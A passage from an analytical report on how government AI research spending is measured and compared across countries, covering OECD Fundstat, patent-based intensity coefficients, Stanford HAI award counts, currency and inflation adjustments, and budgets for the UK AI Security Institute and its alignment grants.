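Coverage has since improved. FCT, Portugal's public research funder, listed 22 databases from ten countries and the European Commission when it joined Fundstat in June 2023. By 2025 the OECD had award data from 19 member countries and several EU programmes. The awards amounted to an average of 58% of those countries' research budgets in official statistics for 2021, weighted by country size.

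The missing 42% matters because it isn't a random sample. Much of it is probably block funding and defence research. If AI makes up 10% of the awards in Fundstat, its true share of all public research would be 7.9% if it made up 5% of the missing funding and 12.1% if it made up 15%, and the database can't be used to tell which is closer.

Countries differ in how much they rely on project grants, so the gap also distorts comparisons. The OECD warns that uneven coverage may bias its estimates for France and Germany in particular. Both countries give large, stable budgets to public research organisations, such as France's CNRS and Germany's Max Planck Society. An AI researcher funded this way may never appear in Fundstat, while one doing the same work on an NSF grant would. A total in dollars would tend to understate French and German spending relative to American spending. AI's share of the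 awards is less affected, because the missing money is absent from both the numerator and the denominator, but it describes only grant-funded research.

According to the OECD, some records are closer to whole programmes, while others cover one component of a project or one agency's contribution to it. Combining databases can also lead to double counting. For example, Portugal's database includes both national awards and EU awards to Portuguese researchers, but Fundstat already has the European Commission's own records, so the overlap must be removed.

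Fundstat is more complete than the official statistics in its coverage of EU funding. GBARD figures for EU countries include what national governments budget for research, but not what EU institutions spend on it from their own budget. Fundstat includes many EU awards and shows them separately, so analysts can see that money, though they still have to decide whether to assign it to the countries where the researchers work.

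### From keywords to trained classifiers

After the AI study, the OECD used Fundstat to study other subjects and changed its methods. Aristodemou, Galindo-Rueda and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring governments’ R&D funding response to COVID-19*, developed automatic tools to find projects on the pandemic. They also classified the funding by the World Health Organization's research priorities and compared the result with scientific publications. The study's keywords include large language models and topic modelling, so the OECD was by then using more than a list of terms.

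Research projects on COVID-19 are much easier to find than projects on AI. The disease got its name in 2020, and few people write "COVID-19" or "SARS-CoV-2" in an abstract when they mean something else, though a project may mention the pandemic only in passing. Success with COVID-19 would therefore be weak evidence of how well the same tools work for AI.

For *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* (2025), the OECD asked researchers which of the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals their work was relevant to. It trained a classifier on their answers and used it to estimate which goals the projects in Fundstat were relevant to. Because the classifier learns from researchers' judgements, it can link a basic chemistry project to clean energy even if the description never mentions energy.

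The new classifier also splits projects between goals. It gives each project a set of probabilities, and the OECD divides the money in proportion. If a $1 million project scores 0.6 for clean energy, 0.3 for industry and 0.1 for no goal, then $600,000 is assigned to energy, $300,000 to industry and $100,000 to no goal. The amounts add up to the project's total, so no money is counted twice.

Something similar for AI would be better than counting abstract B in full, but it would not solve the problem completely, because the probability that a project involves AI is not the share of its budget spent on AI. A classifier might be correct to be 95% sure that the hip surgery study involves AI, even if AI accounts for much less than 95% of the money. To learn the real share, the OECD would have to train the classifier on researchers' estimates of how they divided their budgets.

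Such a method can change a total substantially. In the OECD's 2025 report, energy and environmental goals account for about 20% of the award money in Fundstat in 2023, or nearly $40 billion. (The report's summary gives nearly $200 billion, which appears to be the total for all subjects.) In official budget statistics (GBARD) for the same year, the median OECD country put less than 7% of its research budget into energy and the environment. The two figures cover different money, and the first is a pooled share while the second is a median. But much of the gap must come from how the spending is classified. GBARD files each sum under one main purpose, while the classifier gives credit for relevance, and all but a few of the surveyed researchers considered their work relevant to at least one goal. An AI figure could be inflated in the same way if it relied on researchers to say whether their work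 was relevant to AI.

### Fundstat in 2026

The OECD still describes Fundstat as experimental and as a complement to its official research statistics. National experts on science statistics oversee it through a group on administrative data set up in 2022. The database has grown well beyond the 13 sources used in the AI study, and the version used for the 2025 report includes awards up to 2023.

Fundstat's newest AI totals appear to be for 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. FCT wrote in 2023 that an analysis of AI and COVID-19 funding was awaiting publication. The COVID-19 study came out that October, but the OECD's page on the database gives no AI amounts. The $3.6 billion figure is seven years old and covers 13 funders, so it should not be quoted as what governments now spend on AI research.

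The OECD could probably produce newer figures without much new data. It would first have to extend the list of terms, because a list from 2021 is unlikely to include much of the vocabulary of large language models and would miss projects that use only newer terms. It would then have to apply the new list to every year, because adding new years to the old series would mix changes in the list with changes in spending. With a labelled sample from each country, readers could also tell whether a gap between two countries was larger than the method's error.

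The OECD's newer estimates of AI investment as a whole use AI intensity coefficients, which don't require project records.

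## Estimates from AI shares and procurement records

An AI intensity coefficient is an estimate of AI's share of some kind of spending, such as research or software. Analysts multiply a country's total by the coefficient to get an AI figure. Acharya and Arnold's estimate for China used shares taken from grants and funding calls. In September 2025 the OECD and the European Commission published a version of this method that relies heavily on patents. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate AI investment in all 27 EU countries, and extends parts of the method to the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada.

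Another way to get international figures is to add up public awards, as Stanford HAI does in its AI Index. Neither approach measures government research spending directly, though readers can easily mistake the results for direct measures.

### From a research total to an AI figure

The OECD–Commission method starts with what a country spent in a year on each of ten items, taken mostly from national accounts, the statistics behind GDP. The items include research, software, computer hardware, the pay of IT specialists and brands. The method then multiplies each amount by a coefficient.

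For research, the coefficient is the average of two shares. One is AI's share of the country's international patent applications in 2021, and the other is AI's share of its scientific publications in 2023. If *R* is the country's spending on all research, *p* the patent share and *q* the publication share, then:

AI research = *R* × (*p* + *q*) / 2

In Germany, AI accounted for 2.5% of patents and 15.1% of publications, which average 8.8%. Fonteneau and colleagues put German AI research at €10.8 billion in 2023, which implies that they started from a total of about €123 billion. The result would be very different if they had used only one of the two shares:

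| Share used | AI share of research | German AI research, 2023 (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Patents only | 2.5% | 3.1 |
| Average of the two | 8.8% | 10.8 |
| Publications only | 15.1% | 18.5 |

The highest figure is six times the lowest, and there is no obvious reason to weight the two shares equally. The average depends mostly on AI's share of publications, which is about 14% in a typical EU country, compared with 3% for patents. This is odd for a total that consists mostly of company research, since companies often have little reason to publish.

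Fonteneau and colleagues ran two checks on their estimates, but neither reveals much about the reliability of the research estimate. In the first, they multiplied each coefficient by one plus or minus its standard deviation across countries. For AI's share of patents, the standard deviation is about 2.3 percentage points, or 0.023. Multiplying the average share of 3.1% by 1.023 gives 3.2%, while adding the standard deviation would have given 5.4%. The range for research is therefore narrow because of this arithmetic, which doesn't show that the estimate is precise. In the second check, they replaced several single coefficients with averages of two, which lowered total AI investment in the EU by 6%. The research figure didn't change because its coefficient was already an average and they kept it.

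### What the €257 billion contains

The EU invested an estimated €257 billion in AI in 2023, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion, and €69 billion of this was public. Research accounted for only €33.4 billion of the total and about €5.4 billion of the public investment.

IT specialists' pay makes up about €48 billion of the public €69 billion. To estimate how many of these specialists work on AI, Fonteneau and colleagues divided the number of university places on courses with AI content by the number of IT specialists with degrees. The result is 24% in Germany, 9% in France and 57% in Romania. A country that opens a large AI course would appear to have more AI specialists on its public payroll, even before any of its students graduated. The method may also count some people twice, because national accounts usually value in-house research at cost, which includes pay.

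The word "public" is also misleading here. It covers three groups of industries: public administration and defence, education, and health and social work. Everything else counts as private. A private hospital's AI spending therefore counts as public, while a government grant for research at a company counts as private. Some public research institutes probably count as private too, because the EU's industry classification puts scientific research in a different section from education and government.

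According to the OECD's *What gets measured gets managed*, these estimates mean that the EU had "largely met" its target of €20 billion of AI investment a year by 2030. But €257 billion is nearly thirteen times the target, which suggests that the target and the estimate refer to different things. The Commission's research centre, also using national accounts, had put EU investment at between €12.7 billion and €16 billion for 2020. Real growth could explain part of the gap, but hardly a factor of sixteen or more in three years. Fonteneau and colleagues say their broad definition may give higher figures than usual.

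### Comparing research across countries

The OECD's summary puts AI research at about €90 billion in the United States and about €10 billion each in Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. The British figure appears to be a mistake. The paper's text repeats it, but its tables give €4.98 billion for the United Kingdom.

Business research makes up most of these amounts. The table below shows how Fonteneau and colleagues split each total. The last column is the total multiplied by the public share.

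| Country or region | AI research, 2023 (€ billion) | Share in "public" industries | Amount in "public" industries (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89.8 | 26% | 23.4 |
| EU | 33.4 | 16% | 5.3 |
| Germany | 10.8 | Not given separately | – |
| Japan | 10.5 | 11% | 1.2 |
| United Kingdom | 5.0 | 43% | 2.1 |
| Canada | 2.6 | 46% | 1.2 |

Japan's total is far higher than Britain's, but Britain is ahead in the last column. Anyone quoting the totals as government spending would get both the amounts and the order wrong.

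The last column doesn't show what governments spend on AI in particular, because the method applies the same coefficient to public and private research in a country. If AI makes up 9% of the country's research by this measure, it is counted as 9% of both public and private research. The estimated public share of AI research is therefore the same as the public share of all research. If a government moved its entire AI research budget into cancer research, its AI figure would change only later, as the country's patents and publications changed, and the estimate for business AI research would fall by the same percentage.

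The US figure shows how far off these estimates can be. €23.4 billion was about $25 billion at 2023 exchange rates, more than six times the $3.9 billion that federal agencies reported for AI research in fiscal 2024. The OECD figure covers more, including research that universities fund themselves, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the difference.

### Does AI's share of patents equal its share of spending?

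Fonteneau and colleagues assume that if 5% of a country's patents involve AI, 5% of its research spending goes to AI. This holds only if a euro spent on AI research produces as many patents as a euro spent on other research. They then average the patent share with AI's share of publications.

If *s* is AI's true share of research spending and AI research produces *k* times as many patents per euro as other research, then AI's share of patents is:

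*p* = *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

Suppose AI makes up 10% of spending. If *k* is 1, AI's share of patents is also 10%. If AI researchers patent half as much per euro, for example because they release their code or keep it secret, the share falls to 5.3%. If they patent twice as much, it rises to 18.2%. A difference in patenting habits could make one country appear to spend more than three times as much on AI as another when both spend the same.

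The problem is extreme in small countries. Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no AI patents in 2021, so the baseline estimate of their investment in AI software and hardware is zero. With the alternative coefficients, Romania's estimated total AI investment rises from €3.8 billion to €6.7 billion. Lithuania has the opposite problem. For software and equipment, the method uses AI patents as a share of information technology patents, and Lithuania's share is 133%. The share can exceed 100% because the two categories are defined separately, so a patent can count as AI without counting as information technology. Lithuania's estimated spending on AI software is €1.74 billion, which is more than the €1.30 billion or so that the same calculation implies it spent on all software.

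Company surveys that cover AI offer a more direct test. American companies with at least ten employees funded $29 billion of domestic AI research in 2021, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Business Sector*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). For 2022, NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* shows $37.0 billion, or 5.4% of all the research that companies performed in the country. The 2023 figures in NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference* add up to $64.8 billion, or 9.0%.

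The OECD estimates that private AI research in the United States came to about €66 billion ($72 billion) in 2023, 11% more than the survey figure. That is close for such a rough method, but the match may be luck. The survey figure rose by 75% in a single year, while the OECD's estimate for the EU rose by only 12.7% between 2019 and 2023. If the American estimate grew as slowly as the European one, it must have been far too high for 2022.

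The survey is also imperfect, because more than half of each AI figure for 2022 and 2023 comes from statistical adjustments for missing answers. Some of the jump may therefore not be real, but the error would have to be very large for AI's share of business research to be as stable as it appears in the patent data.

The lag in patent data is also a problem. The newest patents in the study date from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The estimates show AI investment in data and equipment falling in the EU in 2023, which Fonteneau and colleagues attribute largely to a fall in AI's share of patents. It seems very unlikely that European companies and governments cut back on AI equipment that year.

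The American survey also shows why a single national share is risky. In 2022, AI made up about 10% of research by manufacturers of semiconductors and other electronic components but only 0.2% of research by drug companies. A country with a large drug industry could have many patents and very little AI in its research budget, or the reverse, depending on how much each industry patents. Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge that their one-for-one assumption may be inaccurate, with large implications for the results. They suggest using data on individual research projects and public contracts to improve the coefficients. Fundstat could supply the project data for publicly funded research.

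### What the 2025 System of National Accounts will measure

Statistical offices will eventually measure some AI investment directly. In March 2025, the UN Statistical Commission adopted the 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the first to include AI. The commission's parent body, the UN Economic and Social Council, followed in June with the resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025).

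The new standard treats an AI system as a computer program that a company or government owns and uses, much like other software. The guidance behind it asks statistical offices to do three main things:

- Show AI as a separate item within computer software, so that countries can tell AI programs from other programs, as the IMF's *AI, data and the update of the System of National Accounts* explains.
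- Record the cost of producing training data under data, which is a separate asset.
- Treat regular payments for data services as running costs, which don't count as investment.

Machines that contain AI keep their existing classification. The UN Statistics Division gives the example of a self-driving car, which it treats as a car that includes an AI system because its main purpose is still to move people and goods.

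Suppose a tax office spends €2 million on building a model that detects fraud, half of it on preparing the training data. It also pays €200,000 a year for access to company records that the model needs. The accounts would show €1 million of AI software, €1 million of data and €200,000 of running costs. If a science ministry gave a university €2 million to study how such models fail, the resulting investment would count as research, for which the guidance doesn't require a separate AI line.

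The new accounts should therefore give a much better idea of how much AI software governments own and build, but they won't provide a figure for AI research. Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates by 2029 or 2030 at the latest, with tentative figures from a few countries before then.

### Public awards in the AI Index

Stanford HAI's AI Index starts from individual awards, as Fundstat does, but includes government purchases as well as research funding. It counts $20.5 billion in AI-related awards for the United States between 2013 and 2024, and $3.7 billion for European countries.

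| | United States | European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | $15.9 billion | Left out |
| Contracts | $3.9 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Other transaction agreements | $0.65 billion | None |
| Total, 2013–2024 | $20.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| What the amounts record | Money legally bound (obligations) | Value at award, often a ceiling |

(Other transaction agreements are flexible US deals that fall outside the usual rules for government contracts.)

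Stanford HAI finds the awards by searching their descriptions for AI terms, after translating European contracts into English. The list includes the core terms from the OECD's 2021 study and others that the team found with word2vec and checked by hand. A language model then scores the matches, and people review those with low scores and all the high-value contracts. The OECD's summary describes less checking for its own keyword rule, but Stanford HAI gives no recall or false-positive rate either.

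The American grants are the part closest to research. In 2024 they totaled $5.05 billion, about 80% of it from the National Science Foundation and the health department, which includes NIH. That is 29% more than the official figure for all federal AI research that year, even though that figure also covers work in government laboratories. As with the OECD's 2021 totals, the most likely reason is that the search counts the full value of each grant it finds.

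The Defense Department accounts for 73% of US spending on AI contracts and other transaction agreements over the whole period, followed by the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Some of the defence money certainly pays for research, but a Treasury contract is more likely to buy a working system.

The US series also makes growth look faster than it probably was. Grants rose from about $0.4 billion in 2019 to $5.05 billion in 2024, a twelvefold increase. But for 2019, Yamashita and colleagues found $1.6 billion at NIH and the National Science Foundation alone.

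Part of the explanation may be a change in how Stanford HAI counts long awards. Agencies have increasingly added AI work to grants and contracts awarded years earlier. Stanford HAI used to count all the money in such an award, but now counts only the money that follows the first mention of AI. If an agency paid $1 million a year for a five-year project and added AI in the last year, the old method would count $5 million and the new one $1 million. The correction is sensible, but it lowers the estimates for early years most.

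### Why the American and European totals don't compare

Stanford HAI presents the US total of $20.5 billion and the European total of $3.7 billion separately and explains that the data differ. A reader who sees only the numbers could easily divide one by the other and conclude that the United States spends five and a half times as much on AI as the European countries.

The missing European grants alone are enough to invalidate Stanford HAI's comparison of the American and European totals. Grants make up 78% of the American total, but the European total includes none because Stanford HAI could not get comparable data. European governments and the EU do fund AI research through grants. Counting only contracts, the totals are nearly equal, at $3.9 billion for the United States and $3.7 billion for Europe.

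Even this narrower comparison doesn't work, because many of the European amounts are spending ceilings. Governments often sign framework agreements, which set the terms and a maximum budget for purchases over several years. They also use dynamic purchasing systems, which are open lists of approved suppliers. In both cases, the published value is usually the most the government could spend. If a health ministry signs a four-year agreement with a ceiling of €100 million and then orders €12 million of AI services, the European data would show €100 million. The American data would show the same orders as the equivalent of €12 million, spread over the years the ministry placed them.

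A contract's ceiling, or potential value, can be far larger than the amount obligated under it. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* describes a count of 1,743 US federal contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. The Defense Department's share of these had a potential value of $90.7 billion, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. Stanford HAI found $810 million in obligations for AI contracts and other transaction agreements across the whole US government in 2024. The two counts cover different periods and contracts, but the gap of more than a hundredfold shows how far apart figures can be when one uses potential values and the other uses obligations.

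The figures for individual European countries have similar problems. Stanford HAI puts AI contracts at $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. The United Kingdom has about a fifth more contracts than Germany (738 against 611), so most of the difference in value between the two comes from larger British contracts. The British total rose by about $600 million in 2021 and by less than $100 million in 2022. A few large framework agreements would produce this pattern, but so could a year of unusually high actual purchases.

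Coverage also differs within Europe. For EU countries, Stanford HAI used Tenders Electronic Daily, the EU's journal of public contracts. Governments must publish contracts there only above certain values, although some also publish smaller ones. For the United Kingdom, the team also searched several national databases but had to leave out Northern Ireland.

Adding the missing grants would be easier than correcting for the ceilings on framework agreements. Fundstat already holds grant records from many European countries, so an analyst with access could search them using the terms Stanford HAI uses for American grants. Correcting the contract figures would require finding out what each government actually ordered under its agreements, and the published notices often omit even how long an agreement lasts.

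## Putting national figures on a common basis

A careful comparison of two countries' AI spending figures requires seven adjustments. The first two determine which spending to count, and most of the others convert it to the same period, prices and currency.

| Adjustment | Do published data allow it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Match the definition of AI and the funding instruments | Partly, if at least one country publishes a detailed breakdown |
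| 2. Remove what is not research | Rarely |
| 3. Spread multi-year sums over years | Yes, if the funder publishes a yearly plan; otherwise only as an average |
| 4. Align fiscal years | Roughly |
| 5. Correct for inflation | Yes, but only with general price indexes |
| 6. Convert currencies | Yes, but the two usual methods can disagree by a factor of two |
| 7. Count EU contributions once | Yes for research as a whole, less easily for AI |

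### From definitions to prices

Narrowing the more detailed figure is usually easier than widening the other one. NITRD (2026) breaks US spending down by agency and subject, so an analyst can exclude the Defense Department, or the AI work that agencies file under other areas. UKRI publishes only one budget line for AI, so an analyst comparing the two would narrow the US figure.

Excluding spending that is not research is harder. When a budget line mixes research with other spending, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* tells statisticians to estimate the research share and publish the coefficients they used. AI budgets seldom include such a coefficient. The manual also asks for amounts net of outside contracts, much as ONS does in its survey.

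For multi-year sums, a year-by-year spending plan is much better than an average, which hides growth. If the period is unclear, a rough comparison with a larger total can show that the sum is implausibly large for a single year. Colvin and colleagues did this for Tianjin's $15 billion AI fund. If the whole fund had been research money spent in one year, one city's AI research would have accounted for about 6% of all research spending by companies and governments in China.

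The US federal year runs from October to September and the British one from April to March. To match a US year, an analyst can take half of each of two British years, assuming spending is even within each. This adjustment makes little difference when budgets are stable. But UKRI's AI budget rises from £244 million in 2026–27 to £363 million in 2027–28, so the amount that matches US fiscal 2027 is about £304 million, or 24% more than the 2026–27 budget.

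Each country's spending should be adjusted for inflation, using its own prices, before it is converted to a common currency. Otherwise a fall in the pound could look like a cut in British research. At an assumed 2% inflation, the £524 million that UKRI plans for 2029–30 is worth £494 million in 2026–27 prices, and the growth over the period shrinks from 115% to 102%. The available indexes cover prices in general, but AI research probably has an unusual inflation rate, since specialists' pay and the price of computing can move in opposite directions. The OECD's guidance on price indexes for research still dates from 2002, according to its *Annexes to the Frascati Manual*.

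### Exchange rates and purchasing power

A market exchange rate is the price at which currencies trade. Purchasing power parity (PPP) is the rate at which a similar basket of goods and services would cost the same in two countries. NCSES's *Comparing International R&D Expenditures* explains that exchange rates respond to speculation, wars and official intervention, and tend to understate what money buys inside developing countries. PPPs are therefore the usual standard for comparing research spending.

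OECD figures published in March 2026 show how much this choice matters. They cover all research in each economy, most of it done by companies, so they do not compare government spending on AI.

| Conversion | Yuan per dollar | China's research spending in 2024 as a share of the US level |
|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rate | About 7 | About 50% |
| PPP for 2020 | 4 | 90–95% |
| PPP for 2024 | 3.5 | 102% |

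(The OECD's text gives the exchange rate as 6 yuan, but that would put China at about 60%. Its 50% figure implies a rate of about 7.)

ITIF's *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026) bases its claim on the last row, which shows $1.03 trillion for China and $1.01 trillion for the United States. At 3.6 yuan to the dollar instead of 3.5, the United States would still be ahead, so these figures support only the conclusion that the two countries spend about the same amount.

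The choice of conversion also affects trends. Between 2014 and 2024, EU research spending fell from 70% to 60% of the US level at PPP, but from 57% to 43% at exchange rates. The fall is steeper at exchange rates partly because the euro weakened. The United Kingdom is missing from the newest comparisons because NCSES's *Gross domestic expenditures on R&D and R&D intensity* (2026) has no British total for 2024.

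PPP is the better default, but the OECD warns that the available PPPs are designed for GDP, not research, and that later price surveys may change them significantly. A GDP basket includes housing and haircuts, while an AI laboratory mostly buys researchers' time and computing. In *International Comparisons of R&D Expenditure*, Dougherty, Inklaar and colleagues (2007) built PPPs from the prices of research inputs in 19 manufacturing industries, comparing France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom with the United States in 1987 and 1997. Their PPPs differed substantially from GDP PPPs, mostly because of the prices of research labour and materials. They concluded that GDP PPPs were adequate for the other costs.

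An analyst could use the same idea for AI by converting imported hardware at the exchange rate and everything else at PPP. Suppose a budget of *B* yuan has a share *h* that goes on hardware at world prices. With an exchange rate *e* and a PPP *p*, both in yuan per dollar, its value in dollars is:

*B* × (*h*/*e* + (1 − *h*)/*p*)

If 40% of one billion yuan is spent on hardware and converted at an exchange rate of 7 yuan to the dollar, and the rest is converted at a purchasing power parity (PPP) rate of 3.5, the total is about $229 million. Converting the full amount at the exchange rate gives $143 million, and converting it at PPP gives $286 million. Governments don't publish the hardware share of their AI research spending, so it is safer to report both conversions. For China, using PPP instead of the exchange rate can double an estimate, though published estimates for 2018 differ by far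 more.

### Counting EU money once

European governments fund research through their own budgets and through the EU's. The Frascati Manual excludes a country's general contribution to the EU from that country's research figures, except for any part specifically for research. Britain's payment to Horizon Europe is specifically for research, so British totals include it. Adding the EU grants that British researchers win would therefore count some of the money twice.

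Suppose a country pays €100 million into an EU research programme and its researchers win €130 million from it. The €100 million is the right figure for what the government spent, and the €130 million is the right figure for what the country's laboratories received, but adding them to get €230 million gives no meaningful total. A total for the EU as a whole should include national spending and the EU's own awards, but exclude the national contributions.

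For AI, counting by recipient is easier because the European Commission publishes its awards in a searchable form. Counting by contributor requires an estimate, since governments pay for the programme as a whole. The simplest estimate multiplies a country's contribution by AI's share of the programme's awards.

### A worked example

UKRI's AI budget for 2026 to 2030 is £1,584 million. UKRI's nearest US counterpart is the National Science Foundation (NSF), which also funds university research across many fields. The closest comparable US figure is NSF's spending in the AI area, which was $549.4 million for fiscal 2025 according to NITRD.

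The calculation below assumes an exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound, a PPP of $1.50 and US inflation of 3% a year. These are round numbers for illustration, not official rates. At $1.35 to the pound, UKRI's headline total is $2.14 billion, almost four times NSF's figure.

| Step | UKRI | NSF | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition and instruments | £1,584 million | $549 million | UKRI's line omits AI projects that researchers propose themselves; UKRI also funds medical research |
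| 2. Non-research | £1,584 million | $549 million | An unknown part of UKRI's support for companies is not research |
| 3. One year's money | £244 million | $549 million | UKRI's amount is a plan; NSF's is an estimate based on an enacted budget |
| 4. Fiscal years | £244 million | $549 million | The British year starts 18 months after the American one |
| 5. Inflation | £244 million | $574 million | The correction uses general prices |
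| 6. Currency | $329 million | $574 million | At PPP, UKRI's amount would be $366 million |
| 7. EU contributions | $329 million | $574 million | British researchers' EU grants are missing |

UKRI's AI budget for 2026–27 comes to 57% of NSF's. Two of the steps for putting the budgets on a common basis had no effect, because UKRI does not say how much of its company support is research and the Horizon Europe payment is not part of its AI line.

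Step 4 also left the numbers unchanged. The US table includes a figure of $412.0 million for fiscal 2026, but it comes from a budget request that Congress rejected. According to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), the president had asked for $3.9 billion for the whole agency and Congress provided $8.75 billion, only 1% less than in 2025, so the 2025 AI figure is probably a better guide to 2026 than the request. In April 2026 NSF still listed its AI spending for that year as "TBD".

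The next table changes one choice at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | UKRI's AI budget as a share of NSF's |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Treat the four-year total as one year's money | 372% |
| Use the four-year average | 93% |
| Use the rejected US request for 2026 | 79% |
| Add a tenth of UKRI's budget for projects that researchers propose | 77% |
| Convert at PPP | 64% |
| Ignore inflation | 60% |
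| Count NSF's AI work in other areas too | 35% |
| Leave out UKRI's support for companies | 34% |
| Use NSF's own total for AI | 33% |
| Compare with the AI area of all US agencies outside the Defense Department | 20% |

Spreading the money over years matters most by a wide margin, since skipping that step multiplies the result by six and a half. Next comes the choice of what to count. The currency method changes the ratio by about a tenth and inflation by about a twentieth. (For China, where PPP can double an amount, currency would rank much higher.)

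NSF alone has three plausible AI figures for fiscal 2025. NITRD lists $549.4 million for NSF in its AI area, or $890.1 million including AI work in other areas. NSF's own budget document gives $965.2 million for an initiative that includes education and research infrastructure. Comparing that last figure with UKRI's narrow line for Britain would mean comparing a broad definition with a strict one.

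The added tenth in the table is meant to account for projects that researchers proposed, which NSF includes in its AI area but UKRI funds from a separate budget of £815 million in 2026–27. A tenth is at the low end of what Yamashita and colleagues found for the UK research councils, though their definition was broader than NSF's.

In this example, UKRI's dedicated AI budget for 2026–27 is smaller than NSF's, probably by a third or more. But UKRI will be slightly ahead by 2028–29 if it keeps to its plan and NSF's spending only keeps pace with inflation. Neither comparison shows which government spends more on AI research in total.

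### Gaps that arithmetic cannot close

AI spending is hardest to identify in defence research and block funding for universities, and both grew as a share of government research budgets across the OECD in 2024. Total budgets fell by 4.1% after inflation. The main exceptions were defence, up 1.2%, and university block funding, up 2.1%. A count based on project grants therefore probably misses a larger share of AI spending than it did a year earlier.

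In 2026–27 UKRI plans to give English universities £2,258 million in block funding, nine times its budget line for AI. It expects to provide about 64p of this money for every £1 of eligible project funding. Universities are free to choose how to divide the block funding between subjects. If they divided it in the same way as their project grants, £100 million of AI grants would come with another £64 million for AI. The OECD says that statisticians may need surveys to work out how much of a university's block grant pays for research, and they would need to ask a further question to find how much pays for AI research.

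Excluding defence from a comparison of AI spending is easier than including it for every country. The Defense Department and its research agency, DARPA, account for $854.5 million of the US total for AI in fiscal 2025, so an analyst can subtract that amount to get a civilian figure. The official survey of British defence research has no matching AI figure to add. The American defence figure may also be too low, because DARPA reports no AI work in research areas other than AI, despite a request for $1 billion of electronics research in 2026. A civilian comparison, however, leaves out defence research budgets that are growing quickly in some places. They rose by 11.5% in the EU and 17.9% in Japan in 2024.

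Statisticians also have to choose whether to count spending by regional and local governments. Leaving it out for both countries, as Colvin and colleagues did, is consistent but omits a great deal of Chinese spending. Including it means waiting for regional and local data and subtracting any money those governments received from the central government. To publish on time, statisticians may assume that regional budgets grew at the same rate as the central one. That assumption would be risky for AI, since a single city can start a large programme.

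GBARD excludes tax relief, so two governments that support research equally can have very different figures. The OECD recommends reporting the forgone tax as a separate statistic, usually calculated by assuming that companies would have done the same research without the relief. It suggests breaking the amount down by industry, company size and level of government, but not by technology. Where a survey measures AI's share of business research, an analyst could multiply the forgone tax by that share to estimate the relief for AI research. This would assume that companies claim relief for AI research as often as for other research.

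AI spending on public computing facilities is hard to isolate because many fields share them. Under OECD rules, a government counts a research machine when it pays for it, then adds the running costs minus users' fees, so one purchase can distort a year's total. UKRI's budget for the national supercomputing service in Edinburgh is £240 million in 2026–27, almost the same as its entire AI budget, and falls to £135 million two years later. Counting all of the 2026–27 amount as AI would nearly double the British figure. In fiscal 2025, US agencies classed 12% of their spending on computing infrastructure and applications as AI-related, and NSF classed 20% of its own that way. Applying those shares to the Edinburgh service's 2026–27 budget would add between £29 million and £48 million to UKRI's AI budget. The estimate would be better if the service published how much of its computing time went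 to AI projects.

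## What governments report spending on AI safety research

Official research statistics have no category for AI safety, so the available figures come from individual institutions and grant programmes. The best known are the budgets of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the United Kingdom set one up in November 2023 and that ten other countries have created similar bodies.

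### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research plans to 2029–30, DSIT (2025) allocates the institute £66 million for 2025–26 and £240 million over the following four years, at £60 million a year.

DSIT describes the £60 million as funding to maintain current operations, but it is 9% less than the 2025–26 amount even before inflation. At 2% inflation a year, the £60 million for 2029–30 would be worth about £57 million in 2026–27 prices. DSIT warns that its figures are a guide and may differ from what it finally spends.

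In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed an additional £120 million for the institute, equal to half the four-year plan's total, but gave no period for it. The money would add £30 million a year if spread evenly over the four years to 2029–30, raising the annual budget to £90 million, but only £12 million a year if spread over ten. Until DSIT revises its plans, £60 million is the best figure for 2026–27.

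According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the £240 million is part of the £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, so adding the two figures would count the institute's funding twice.

### The institute's grants

The institute also funds outside researchers. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on AI security and safety, with grants of up to £200,000. The fund would cover 25 projects at the maximum grant.

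A larger programme, the Alignment Project, supports research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. It started in 2025 with £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of that, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and Microsoft and others gave additional support, so the British government's share is at most £21.4 million.

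The public share may be lower still. At the launch, the UK government offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million of cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and investment from private venture capital funds. If the £27 million includes the credits, the public share is at most £16.4 million. The project's backers also include UKRI and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, so some of the same money could also be counted in UKRI's AI budget or in a Canadian total.

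The first 60 grants went to projects in eight countries. A count of British government funding should include the government's share of all 60, while a count of safety research done in Britain should include only the British projects.

The £27 million is also hard to convert into an annual figure. The government said in February that a second round was due to open, but the AI Security Institute's website for *The Alignment Project* lists applications as closed. It also says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

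None of these announcements makes clear whether the grants come out of the institute's £60 million or £66 million budget. If they do, adding them to the budget counts them twice. It is safer to treat the grants as part of the institute's budget unless DSIT states otherwise.

### The US centre and its ceiling

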